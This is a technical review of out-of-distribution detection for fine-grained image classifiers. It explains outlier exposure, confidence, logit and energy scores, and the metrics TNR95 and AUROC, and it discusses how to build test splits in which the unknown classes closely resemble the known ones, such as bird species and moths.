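# Detecting novel classes that resemble known ones: outlier exposure in fine-grained image classification

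## What the detector has to do and how its success is measured

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier learned in training. A system that can do this can withhold its answer and pass the image to a person. Detection is hardest in fine-grained classification, where every class is a variant of one kind of thing, such as a species of bird or a model of car, because an unfamiliar input is likely to be another variant. Outlier exposure, a well-known approach, trains the classifier to be uncertain on a large collection of unrelated images. Uncertainty learned from pictures of furniture may or may not carry over to an unfamiliar bird.

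A classifier trained on 200 species of bird has 200 outputs in its last layer, one per species, and a final step turns them into probabilities that sum to one. It has no output for "none of these", so it will assign a photograph of a 201st species to one of the 200 it learned. The only possible sign of the error is a low probability for the species it chose.

Classifiers are often highly confident even when the class is unknown to them. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues, 2025) describes wildlife models as normally overconfident on unknown animals, including SpeciesNet, which covers about 2,000 kinds of animals. This happens partly because the step that turns raw outputs into probabilities uses the exponential function, so a modest lead for one class becomes near-certainty. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and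 Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a network that classifies handwritten digits gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91% when it was fed random noise.

A network can also be overconfident about a new bird because the bird resembles known species. It has a bill and wings, perhaps the same eye-stripe as a species on the list, and the network has learned to treat such features as evidence. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUBE*, a study of insect recognition, that the hardest unknown species may lie close to only a few known ones, and that the network can assign them to one of these with high confidence. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026), which follows images through a network's successive layers, likewise says that an unknown resembling the known classes often takes the path of one plausible class and ends in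 a confident answer.

Adding species to a classifier's list only postpones the problem. In May 2026 iNaturalist, a platform where people share and identify photographs of wild organisms, announced a model update with over 1,300 new taxa (species or other biological groups). Before the update, the model could not output any of them. Vision-language models, which match a picture against names in text, have the same weakness because someone has to supply the names. *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for species discovery, attributes their closed-set bias to these limited lists.

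### Known classes and unknown inputs

A known class is one that the classifier learned to name. An image of a known class is in-distribution (ID), and an image of anything else is out-of-distribution (OOD). For classification, the distribution that matters is the one over labels, not the one over pixels. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires that OOD samples share no labels with the training data.

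*Mixture Outlier Exposure* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two granularities of OOD input by how closely they resemble the known classes. For a bird classifier, a coarse-grained OOD image shows a different kind of thing, such as a car, while a fine-grained one shows an unseen bird species.

When the known classes are fine-grained, such as species, it is also clear that the detector should reject a novel class. With everyday classes, this can be uncertain. Suppose a network trained on "cat" and nine other everyday categories is shown a leopard. Zhang and colleagues doubt that rejection is clearly the right answer, because one might equally want the network to extend its cat category to include leopards. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) note that the classes in a bird dataset all differ along one axis of variation, species, and that a network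 can reasonably learn from enough examples what makes two species different. They contrast this with a common test that trains a network on classes such as aeroplane, car, ship and truck, and then expects it to reject bicycles, bees, porcupines and babies. A network could succeed on that test by learning what defines the classes, or just by detecting low-level differences between the two collections of pictures.

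A detector that relies on appearance can't separate a new class from a known one if the two look the same. In March 2026, ornithologists described the Tokara Leaf Warbler, a Japanese bird that had until then been taken for Ijima's Leaf Warbler. According to SciTechDaily's *Rare Bird Species Discovered in Japan After Hiding in Plain Sight*, the two look the same, and only DNA and song separate them. A classifier with Ijima's warbler among its known classes would give the Tokara bird that label, and the bird's appearance would not reveal the error. Location would be a better clue, since the two live on island groups about 1,000 km apart.

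### New classes, new conditions and two names for one task

Researchers distinguish semantic shift, in which a new class appears, from covariate shift, in which the images change but the classes stay the same. Huo and colleagues give the example of infrared pictures taken at night, which look very different from the daylight photographs in the training set but show known species. The right response is to name the animal, so a detector that rejects everything unusual would fail on these pictures.

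With X for the image and Y for its class, covariate shift changes the distribution P(X) while the set of classes stays the same. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, semantic shift changes P(Y) and, as a result, P(X) too. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) instead defines semantic shift as a change in the probability of a class given the image, with P(X) unchanged. This definition separates the two kinds of shift in theory, but an unseen species nearly always brings images unlike any in training, so the survey's definition suits the bird case better.

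Real deployments mix the two shifts. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant-disease images, lists changes in lighting and partly hidden plants along with unfamiliar crops and healthy flowers, which look similar but are botanically distinct. A useful detector accepts known plants in bad light but rejects the flowers. The survey allows for exceptions, such as in medical imaging, where a hospital may want a model to decline any image that differs from its training images, whatever the reason.

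This distinction also helps clarify two common terms, near-OOD and far-OOD. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) uses them for OOD images that are, respectively, more and less similar to the known classes in meaning or looks. The terms are close to fine- and coarse-grained but not equivalent. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a standard collection of benchmarks, reserves near-OOD for semantic shift alone, while its far-OOD sets also have an obvious covariate shift. But for a classifier of ten everyday categories, its near-OOD images come from other collections of everyday things, which are much less like the known classes than one warbler is like another.

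The task has two names, open-set recognition and OOD detection. Vaze and colleagues define open-set recognition as producing two outputs per image: probabilities over the known classes, assuming the image belongs to one of them, and a score for whether that assumption holds. OOD detection for classifiers requires the same two outputs, but the testing conventions differ. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class and hold out some classes as unknowns, whereas OOD researchers train on a whole dataset and take their unknowns from other datasets. Open-set recognition also discourages additional training data, which OOD detection permits. Outlier exposure therefore belongs to the OOD tradition, although the held-out-class splits that test it on lookalikes follow the open-set one.

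### From features to scores

Most builders start with a network pretrained on a large general image collection such as ImageNet, then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on their own data. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, started with ImageNet weights for a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, and trained it for 90 passes over their fine-grained images. For the methods that use outliers, they fine-tuned it for another 10 passes.

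Just before its last layer, such a network has reduced the image to a list of numbers, the feature vector h. The space of all these vectors is the feature space. Images that the network treats alike lie close together in it, so that photographs of one species tend to form a cluster. From h the last layer computes one number per known class, the logit. Tan and colleagues write the logit of class c as

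$$z_c = w_c^\top h + b_c,$$

where training sets the weights w_c and the constant b_c. A logit can take any value. The softmax function turns the K logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}.$$

Three basic detection scores come straight from these quantities, and for each of them a higher value points towards a known class. The oldest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), or simply the confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

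$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_c p_c.$$

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, skip the softmax and take the largest logit as it stands:

$$S_{\text{logit}} = \max_c z_c.$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combine all the logits in a quantity they call energy, which is lower for familiar inputs. Reversing its sign gives a score that runs in the same direction as the others. In its simplest form, with the adjustable temperature at 1, it is

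$$S_{\text{energy}} = -E = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}.$$

The softmax discards the overall level of the logits and keeps only the differences between them. If a classifier with three classes gives an image logits of 12, 6 and 5, its confidence is 99.7%. A second image with logits of 7, 1 and 0 gets the same confidence, although its largest logit and its negative energy are both lower by 5. The logarithm of the confidence equals the maximum logit minus the negative energy, so raising both by the same amount leaves the confidence unchanged. Liu and colleagues show a similar pair of real images. A network for classifying everyday objects gave a confidence of 1.0 to an image of such an object and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

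Confidence has another defect, which matters more as the known classes become more alike. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that a classifier with many similar classes spreads its probability among them, so a familiar image can score low merely because its exact class is hard to determine. For example, a warbler whose near-twin is also a known class might get logits of 12, 12 and 0. Confidence then falls to 50%, while the maximum logit is still 12 and the negative energy is 12.7.

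However, none of the three scores can compensate for features that fail to separate unseen species from known ones. Each score is computed from the logits, which depend on the image only through h. If a photograph of an unseen species maps to the same point in feature space as a photograph of a known species, all three scores will be the same for both photographs.

### The threshold and the three measures

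The detector compares an image's score S(x) with a threshold τ. If S(x) ≥ τ, it accepts the image and lets the classifier name it; otherwise it rejects the image as unknown. Liu and colleagues choose τ from known-class images alone, so that the detector accepts a large fraction of them, usually 95%. This is convenient because builders seldom have images of the unknown classes the detector will encounter. However, it doesn't fix the error rate on those images, which may be almost anything.

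TNR95 and FPR95 measure how well a detector rejects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class images. Known-class images count as positive and OOD images as negative. TNR95, the true negative rate, is therefore the share of OOD inputs the detector rejects, and FPR95, the false positive rate, is the share it wrongly accepts. The two add up to 100%, so either can be calculated from the other.

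AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of known images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as τ varies over all possible values. Hendrycks and Gimpel more usefully interpret the area as the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image. Guessing yields 50% and perfect separation 100%.

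A small invented example shows how far apart these measures can lie. Suppose a bird classifier gives 20 photographs of known species the following confidences:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.69, 0.63, 0.55, 0.46, 0.31

To accept 95% of them, the detector must accept 19 of the 20, so τ is 0.46. Ten photographs of unseen species then arrive.

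| Confidence of the unseen bird | Known images that score higher (of 20) | Decision at τ = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 8 | accept |
| 0.83 | 12 | accept |
| 0.76 | 14 | accept |
| 0.72 | 15 | accept |
| 0.71 | 15 | accept |
| 0.66 | 16 | accept |
| 0.58 | 17 | accept |
| 0.50 | 18 | accept |
| 0.40 | 19 | reject |
| 0.28 | 20 | reject |

The detector rejects two of the ten unseen images, so TNR95 is 20% and FPR95 is 80%. It would give the other eight birds the wrong name. AUROC is the share of pairs of one known and one unseen image in which the known image scores higher, with a tie counting as half. The middle column adds up to 154 of the 200 pairs, so AUROC is 77%. That is "fair" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale, which they themselves call debatable.

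The gap arises because AUROC gives all the known images equal weight, while TNR95 depends on the few that score lowest. Most of the known birds here score well above most of the unseen ones. But the photograph at 0.46, perhaps of a bird half hidden by leaves, forces the threshold below the scores of nearly all the unseen birds. If it had scored 0.67, τ would have risen to 0.55 and TNR95 to 30%, while AUROC would have risen only from 77% to 78.5%. A builder could also give up the 95% requirement and set τ at 0.75. The detector would then reject seven of the ten unseen birds, but also six of the 20 known ones.

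Zhang and colleagues report both measures and regard TNR95 as better for distinguishing detectors, because a high value is much harder to reach. With samples this small, TNR95 is also unstable, as the single photograph at 0.46 shows. Neither measure reflects whether an accepted image of a known species is given the right name, so researchers also report classification accuracy on the known classes.

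## Building a test in which the unknowns resemble the known classes

A detector's TNR95 or AUROC depends on the unknown images used to test it, and easy images raise the score. For years the usual test paired two unrelated datasets. Researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten everyday classes such as trucks and horses, then measured how well it rejected images from SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. A house number differs from a photograph of a horse in colour, texture and layout as well as in subject. A detector can use any of these differences to reject the house number, but most of them disappear when the known and unknown classes are all bird species.

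Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, tested the same networks on three increasingly difficult sets of unknowns. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on half of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. The unknowns were random noise, photographs of scenes from Places, another large dataset, and the other 500 ImageNet classes. With confidence as the score, AUROC was 97.6% on noise, 82.3% on scenes and 78.5% on the held-out classes. They then trained a second network to give even probabilities to a set of background images, much as outlier exposure does. This raised AUROC by almost nine points on the scenes, to 91.0%, but by only one point on the held-out classes, to 79.5%. Testing only on another dataset would therefore have hidden how little the extra training helped with unknowns from the same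 dataset.

The choice of test can change which method scores higher. Vaze and colleagues compared detectors for CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10. When the unknowns were noise, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 95.7%, against 73.5% for a network trained without outliers and scored by its maximum logit. When the unknowns were CIFAR-10 images, which look much like the training set, outlier exposure dropped to 75.7% and the other network reached 77.7%. Outlier exposure thus lost its 22-point advantage, but the two-point difference is weak evidence that the other network is better, because the figures for outlier exposure came from the method's original publication and not from a matched run.

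### Splitting one dataset into known and unknown classes

The remedy is to take the unknowns from the same dataset as the known classes. The procedure below follows Zhang and colleagues.

1. Choose a dataset whose classes are all variants of one kind of thing, preferably with a hundred classes or more.
2. Pick some of the classes at random and remove all their images from the training and validation data. These images are the fine-grained OOD inputs.
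3. Train the classifier on the remaining classes, keeping some of their images back for the test.
4. Repeat the draw and the training several times, with the same number of held-out classes each time.
5. Add images from other datasets as coarse-grained OOD inputs, and report the two kinds separately. A pooled figure would let easy rejections of cars make up for missed birds.
6. If the training uses auxiliary outliers, remove everything from them that is related to either kind of test unknown.
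7. Tune the method's settings on spare images of known classes and spare auxiliary outliers, never on the test unknowns.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to four public datasets: FGVC-Aircraft, Stanford Cars, a butterfly collection and North American Birds. They call the resulting environments Aircraft, Car, Butterfly and Bird. Each has three random splits, and the ranges in the table cover all three.

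| Environment | Known classes | Held-out classes | Training images | Test images, known | Test images, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 90 | 10 | 5,380–5,400 | 3,000–3,003 | 330–333 |
| Car | 150 | 46 | 5,574–5,664 | 6,131–6,210 | 1,831–1,910 |
| Butterfly | 150 | 50 | 6,813–7,072 | 11,019–11,513 | 3,458–3,952 |
| Bird | 200 | 55 | 7,219–7,377 | 8,446–8,547 | 2,149–2,250 |

The paper's comparison with earlier work gives 12 held-out classes for Aircraft, but each published split lists 10, which must be right because the dataset has 100 classes and 90 are known. The training sets are small, with about 60 images per class for Aircraft and fewer than 40 for Bird.

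Repeating the draw of held-out classes matters most for Aircraft. Each draw holds out only 10 classes, so each class supplies about a tenth of the unknown images, and one distinctive class can noticeably change the result. The same confidence-based detector rejected 29.9% of the held-out aircraft on one split and 15.9% on another. Even across three draws, only 26 of the dataset's 100 classes serve as unknowns.

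For each environment, the other three datasets supply the coarse-grained unknowns. The Bird classifier is therefore also tested on butterflies, cars and aircraft.

The auxiliary outliers came from WebVision 1.0, a set of images collected from Flickr and Google by searching for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Some of those categories are birds or cars, so Zhang and colleagues used the categories' identifiers in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, to find and delete images related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds. This removed about 491,000 images and left about 1.95 million. The loss hardly matters for training, since their own method used at most 70,000 outliers in its 10 passes. However, the filter checks an image's category rather than its content, so a bird in an image found by searching for "birdhouse" could remain.

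### Grading the unknowns by resemblance

Choosing the held-out classes at random mixes easy unknowns with hard ones. The Airbus A330-200 is a hard unknown if the A330-300 is a known class, because the two look nearly the same. An aircraft from a manufacturer with no known classes is easier because no known class resembles it as closely. Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to separate these cases, sorting held-out classes by how much they resemble the known ones.

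Its birds come from a dataset called CUB, which has 200 species. Each photograph carries labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. For every species i, Vaze and colleagues list how often each attribute occurs and scale the list to length one, which gives a vector m_i. The similarity of two species is the dot product of their vectors. It equals 1 if the attributes occur in the same proportions and 0 if the species have none in common. What counts for an unseen species u is its similarity to the closest species in the known set C:

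$$d(u) = \max_{k \in C} \; m_u \cdot m_k.$$

Suppose there were only three attributes: a hooked bill, a yellow breast and wing bars. A known species has them in 0%, 90% and 80% of its photographs. An unseen species with 0%, 80% and 90% would have a similarity of 0.99 to it, while one with 90%, 0% and 30% would have a similarity of 0.21. The first would be a hard unknown, and the second would be an easy one if no other known species were closer to it.

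Vaze and colleagues ranked the unseen species by this number and divided them into easy, medium and hard groups. To choose the known species, they sampled a million combinations and kept the one whose unknowns were hardest.

The aircraft dataset needs no attribute labels because its classes are already arranged by manufacturer, family and variant. An easy unknown comes from a manufacturer with no known classes. A medium one shares a manufacturer with a known class but not a family, and a hard one is a new variant within a known family, like the A330-200 above.

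For cars, the benchmark grades the difficulty of unknown classes by their names, which give the make, model, body type and year. Easy unknowns share only the make with a known class. Medium ones share the make and model but differ in body type, and hard ones differ only in the year. Vaze and colleagues found the medium and hard cars about equally similar to the known ones, so they merged the two groups. They also call cars the most troublesome of the three datasets to grade, since similarity in name may not match similarity in appearance.

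| Dataset | Known classes (test images) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 100 (2,884) | 32 (915) | 34 (1,004) | 34 (991) |
| Aircraft | 50 (1,668) | 20 (667) | 17 (565) | 13 (433) |
| Cars | 98 (3,948) | 76 (3,170) | merged with hard | 22 (923) |

The unknown birds graded as harder were harder to detect. AUROC for the maximum logit was 88.3% on the easy ones and 79.3% on the medium and hard ones combined. Resemblance also matters more than the number of unknown classes. In a larger version of the benchmark built on ImageNet, switching from easy to hard unknowns lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, while going from 1,000 randomly chosen unknown classes to 10,000 lowered it by about 0.6 points.

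The ImageNet version instead measures resemblance by adding up an unknown's distances to all 1,000 known classes in the ImageNet hierarchy, so a class that is very close to one known class but far from the other 999 can count as easy. This suits fine-grained work poorly because, as Tan and colleagues point out, the dangerous unknown may lie close to only a few known species. The nearest-class measure used for the birds seems better for building a test. Its main drawback in the published benchmark is that each dataset has a single fixed split, so readers can't tell how much a result depends on which classes were chosen.

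Biological taxonomy provides a way to grade how similar unknowns are to known classes when nobody has labelled their attributes. In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) split iNat2021, a collection of 10,000 species from iNaturalist, by the number of taxonomic levels between an unknown species and the closest group it shares with a known one. Species one step apart share a genus, those two steps apart share a family, and those three steps apart share an order. Their bird test has 745 known species and 741 held-out ones. Of the held-out species, 297 are one step away from a known species, and 94 are four steps away, which means they share only the class of birds. Unknowns five to seven steps away include other animals and, at the greatest distance, plants and fungi.

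Detection generally became easier as the unknown classes grew more distant from the known ones, but it worsened again for plants and fungi. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants look familiar because they often appear in the background of the training photographs. Since distant subjects are not always easy to detect, it is safer to test with several kinds of coarse-grained OOD images than with one.

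### Open-Insect and its undescribed species

All these tests simulate novelty with classes that somebody has already named. In *Open-Insect* (2025), Chen, Lang and colleagues tried to get closer to real novelty. They studied moths, which ultraviolet lights attract to camera traps in large numbers and which can often be identified by sight. Over 80% of insect species still lack a scientific description, so a monitoring system will photograph some of them. The known classes come from the AMI dataset, a benchmark for insect monitoring that Jain and colleagues introduced in *Insect Identification in the Wild* (2024). Its classes are extremely similar and have very uneven numbers of images.

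Open-Insect has a separate classifier for each of three regions. To find stand-ins for undiscovered local species, Chen and colleagues extended each region by 1 degree of latitude and 3 degrees of longitude, then listed the moths recorded in the enlarged area that were not among the known classes. They extended longitude more because species change faster from north to south than from east to west. The added strip had to be narrow enough that its moths could plausibly live inside the region too, but wide enough to contain a fair variety.

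| Region | Known species | Local unknown species | Of these, in the same genus as a known species | Auxiliary species for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern North America | 2,497 | 617 | 463 | 8,000 |
| Western Europe | 2,603 | 458 | 323 | 8,000 |
| Central America | 636 | 1,724 | 772 | 4,000 |

All regions share two further groups. One is 4,662 moth species that occur in Australia, which stand in for introduced or invasive moths. The other is 35,000 images of other creatures that might turn up in a trap, mostly insects and some arachnids. The Australian moths are much more distantly related to the known species than the local unknowns are. Only 553 of them, or 12%, share a genus with a known North American species, compared with 75% of North America's local unknowns. The local unknowns were the hardest to detect, as Chen and colleagues expected.

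The smallest and most realistic part of the benchmark consists of 197 moth photographs from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, showing 133 species outside the known classes. Of these species, 59 are probably new to science according to the paper's main text, or 57 according to a table caption. Taxonomists have not yet formally described them, but the DNA of each differs by more than 1.5% from its closest match in a reference database, a common threshold for separating sibling species. Because this identification relies on DNA, it doesn't depend on how distinctive the moths look in photographs.

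Chen and colleagues used these images to check whether success on the simulated unknowns predicts success on real ones. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 5% of known-class images, then counted how many of the Panama photographs it flagged. They treat unknowns as the positive class, so their "true positive rate" is the same quantity as TNR95. Detectors that did well on the simulated local species tended to do well on the Panama photographs. This supports using neighbouring species as stand-ins for unknowns, though 197 images allow only a rough check.

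They also tested whether a detector could succeed by using the background instead of the insect. On a subset of 859 known and 1,433 unknown images from Central America, they painted over either the moth or everything around it. The detector's AUROC was 80.0% on the original pictures, 76.0% without the background and 46.6% without the moth, which is slightly worse than guessing. Some of the drop without the background probably came from imprecise masks that also removed legs and antennae. The same check would be worth running on any home-made split, since photographs of a rare species may all come from one place or one photographer.

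This benchmark contains only high-resolution images, because few camera-trap images have expert labels, so its results don't measure performance on the blurred or distant moths that cameras capture in the field. Tan and colleagues evaluated their insect detector on the benchmark's Central American part in October 2026.

### Outliers that overlap with the test classes

If the auxiliary outliers include the species used as test unknowns, the detector has already trained on the classes it is supposed to detect as novel. A 2019 study by Perera and Patel trained with ImageNet as a labelled outlier set and took its test unknowns from CUB and Stanford Dogs. Zhang and colleagues object that ImageNet has many classes of birds and dogs, which arguably makes detection trivial.

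A milder form of the problem can affect tests between datasets. Roady and colleagues removed the 18 classes that ImageNet and Places have in common, so that no known class would be counted as unknown. But the background images for their ImageNet classifier and the scenes in the test both came from Places. Part of the nine-point gain may therefore come from training on Places photographs. The gain was only one point on held-out ImageNet classes, where the classifier didn't have this advantage.

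The WebVision filter is the strictest option because it removes the whole subject, so a network trained on the filtered set has seen no labelled outlier birds, cars, butterflies or aircraft. Whatever it learns about new birds must come from unrelated images. This is the right design for testing whether ordinary outlier exposure generalises.

If the auxiliary outliers include no moths, the test can't show whether related outliers would help, such as photographs of moths from another continent that a builder already has. Chen and colleagues therefore allow other moths as outliers but exclude every species in the test. They also exclude whole genera that have several species among the unknowns and none among the known classes. If another member of such a genus were an outlier, the network could learn to reject anything that looks like the genus, and would score well without telling species apart.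 When a genus also has known species, its other members may stay as outliers, because a network that rejected everything resembling the genus would reject the known species too.

### Pretraining data that contain the unknowns

If the pretraining data included the held-out species, the network may already have features that set them apart, even though they were removed from the training set. Lang and colleagues warn that this can make a method look better than it would be on species new to the network. Vaze and colleagues may have seen this effect in their ImageNet tests, where one model detected unknown classes unusually well for its classification accuracy. It had been pretrained on some of the "unknown" categories.

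This threat applies to the environments of Zhang and colleagues because their networks start from ImageNet weights. When they filtered WebVision, which uses the same 1,000 categories as ImageNet, about a fifth of the images were related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds, which suggests how large the overlap may be. All the methods they compare start from the same kind of pretraining, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the absolute rejection rates.

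The cleanest solution is to train from scratch, as Lang and colleagues did, but this takes a lot of data. They had 210,323 training photographs for their 745 bird species, whereas the Bird environment has about 7,000 for its 200 classes. For small datasets, Vaze and colleagues instead pretrained their fine-grained classifiers on an unrelated subject, using images from Places without labels.

A test builder may still want to use a model pretrained on the same subject, because that model could well be the one deployed. The builder can then remove any unknown species that appear in the model's pretraining data. Chen and colleagues did this for BioCLIP, a general model for recognising species. Of the 617 local unknowns in Northeastern North America, only 418 were absent from BioCLIP's training data, so almost a third had to be removed. In Western Europe 447 of 458 remained, and in Central America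 1,537 of 1,724.

Such a check requires a published list of the training data, which many large models lack. For those models, the best available evidence comes from species that entered the test only after training ended. This is one advantage of a changing benchmark such as *TerraIncognita*, and of the Panama moths, as long as their photographs have not since been included in a training set.

### Known classes that are too broad

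Testing a CIFAR-10 classifier on unknowns from CIFAR-100 raises the question of whether a leopard should count as a cat. The test penalizes a network that confidently answers "cat", but Zhang and colleagues note that this is the desired answer in research on subpopulation shift, where known classes gain new subtypes. The score therefore mixes detection failures with disagreements about what the label means.

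Vaze and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier trained on two classes, a Labrador and a British Shorthair cat, and then shown a poodle and a Sphynx cat. The training data can't determine whether the classes represent breeds, which would make both new animals unknown, or simply dogs and cats, which would make both known.

Holding out classes from a fine-grained dataset largely ensures that the unknowns resemble the known classes, because the classes all differ in the same respect, such as species. Real class lists are often less uniform and may contain "gull" alongside twenty individual warbler species. An unseen gull species would still belong to the known class "gull", so it isn't a fair test of novelty, and a builder should hold out warbler species instead.

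Even in a fine-grained dataset, some unknown classes may look identical to known ones. The hardest unknowns in Stanford Cars differ from a known class only in the year. If the manufacturer changed nothing visible between the two years, no detector could tell the cars apart from a photograph, and a failure on that pair would be due more to the labels than to the method. Inspecting the closest pairs by eye before the first test run is an easy way to find such cases.

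## Training with auxiliary outliers and what it achieves

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) proposed outlier exposure (OE), which trains a network to be uncertain on a varied sample of unrelated photographs. They proposed it because developers rarely know which unknowns a system will encounter, while unrelated photographs are plentiful. They expected the network to be uncertain on other unknowns as well. When the known classes are birds, OE works well for detecting cars or furniture but hardly works at all for detecting new kinds of bird.

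### The loss and the training run

The training minimises a sum of two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big].$$

The first part of the training loss is the ordinary classification loss, averaged over images x of known classes with labels y. The second part, averaged over auxiliary outliers x′, is the cross-entropy between the classifier's probabilities and a uniform target, which gives each of the K known classes a probability of 1/K. For 200 bird species, the target is 0.5% each.

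The weight β sets how much the second part counts. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images, which hardly changed classification accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tried 0.5, 1 and 5, and chose 1 in all four of their environments.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest replacing the uniform target with one that follows the class frequencies when some known classes have far more images than others, although the uniform target worked well enough on their datasets. Another design adds an output for "none of these". *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* includes a plant-disease classifier of this type, which had to be retrained from ImageNet weights because adding a class disrupts the features of a fine-tuned model. OE adds no outputs, so it can start from a classifier that is already trained.

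With the settings that Zhang and colleagues used, the procedure is as follows.

1. Train the classifier on the known classes alone.
2. Fill each batch with 32 images of known classes and 64 outliers. The outliers need no labels.
3. Compute both parts of the loss, add them with weight β, and update the network.
4. Continue for 10 passes over the known-class images, with a learning rate that starts at 0.001 and falls along a cosine curve.
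5. Use the confidence as the detection score, and set the threshold on known-class images as before.

Since each part of the loss is an average, β = 1 gives the 64 outliers together the same weight as the 32 known images. Ten training passes on Bird use roughly 145,000 outliers, about 7% of the filtered collection.

Fine-tuning is a compromise to save time and memory. When Hendrycks and colleagues instead trained a CIFAR-10 network with outliers from the start, its classification error was 4.3%, against 5.3% for the fine-tuned network. Detection improved too. At a threshold that caught 95% of the unknowns, the network wrongly rejected 6.2% of known images, down from 9.5%. (This is what their paper calls FPR95. It treats unknowns as the positive class, so it is not comparable with FPR95 as the share of unknowns accepted.)

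### What the loss does to an outlier's logits

The logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. Substituting this into the second part of the loss gives, for a single outlier,

$$\ell = \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j} \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k.$$

The first term is the negative energy, and the second is the mean logit. The derivative of the first term with respect to z_k is the softmax probability p_k, and that of the second is 1/K, so

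$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{K}.$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so it lowers the logit of any class whose probability is above 1/K and raises the logit of any class below it, in proportion to the distance from 1/K. Suppose a 200-species classifier gives a photograph of a sofa a 90% probability of being a robin and spreads the other 10% evenly. The gradient is 0.895 for the robin and about −0.0045 for each other species. Training therefore lowers the robin's logit sharply and raises the others slightly, until all 200 are equal.

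The outlier term's gradients with respect to the logits add up to zero, so it flattens the logits without directly changing their average. An unseen bird is in neither part of the loss, so its logits change only to the extent that the network computes similar features for it and for the training images.

Because the loss flattens all the probabilities, not just the largest, ℓ can serve as the detection score, with high values indicating a known class. Hendrycks and colleagues found that replacing confidence with ℓ on networks already trained with OE raised average AUROC from 92.2% to 95.5% on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with small images. The gain on CIFAR-100 was only 0.6 points.

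### Which outliers help

Hendrycks and colleagues found that outliers should be real and varied. When they used known images with added noise as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected new unknowns no better than before. Images from a generative network helped only slightly, raising AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the same classifier with real outliers then raised it to 97.2%.

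The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was trained with outliers from 10, 30 and 50 CIFAR-100 classes, the area under its precision-recall curve, another summary of detection over all thresholds, was 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3% respectively. Cutting a collection of 80 million small web images to 50,000 made a negligible difference.

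The outliers need not resemble the unknowns in the test set. For example, a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at rejecting emojis. But it can help if the outliers resemble the known data. In experiments with text, detection improved significantly after Hendrycks and colleagues processed the outliers to look more like the known texts. Otherwise, a network may reduce the loss by learning a superficial difference between the outliers and the known data. A bird classifier trained with furniture as outliers, for instance, could rely on almost any difference between birds and furniture.

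Results in an appendix to the 2018 paper already showed that OE helped little when the unknown classes resembled the known ones. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, OE raised the average AUROC over eight sets of unknowns from 66.5% to 90.6%, but on one of those sets, which consisted of 69 other kinds of scene, AUROC rose only from 61.5% to 63.1%. A CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10 likewise gained just 0.3 points.

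In two other tests in the same appendix, by contrast, AUROC rose with OE, from 87.9% to 93.3% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100, and from 72.8% to 97.9% for a Tiny ImageNet classifier tested on the other 800 ImageNet classes. In the second test, the outliers came from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, so they probably included many relatives of both the known and the unknown classes. Cropping may also have helped, since all the known images were cropped around their object, but the unknown ones only where possible. Still, these results show that OE can help with unknowns from a similar collection, though they do not show that it helps when every known class is a species of bird and the outliers contain no birds.

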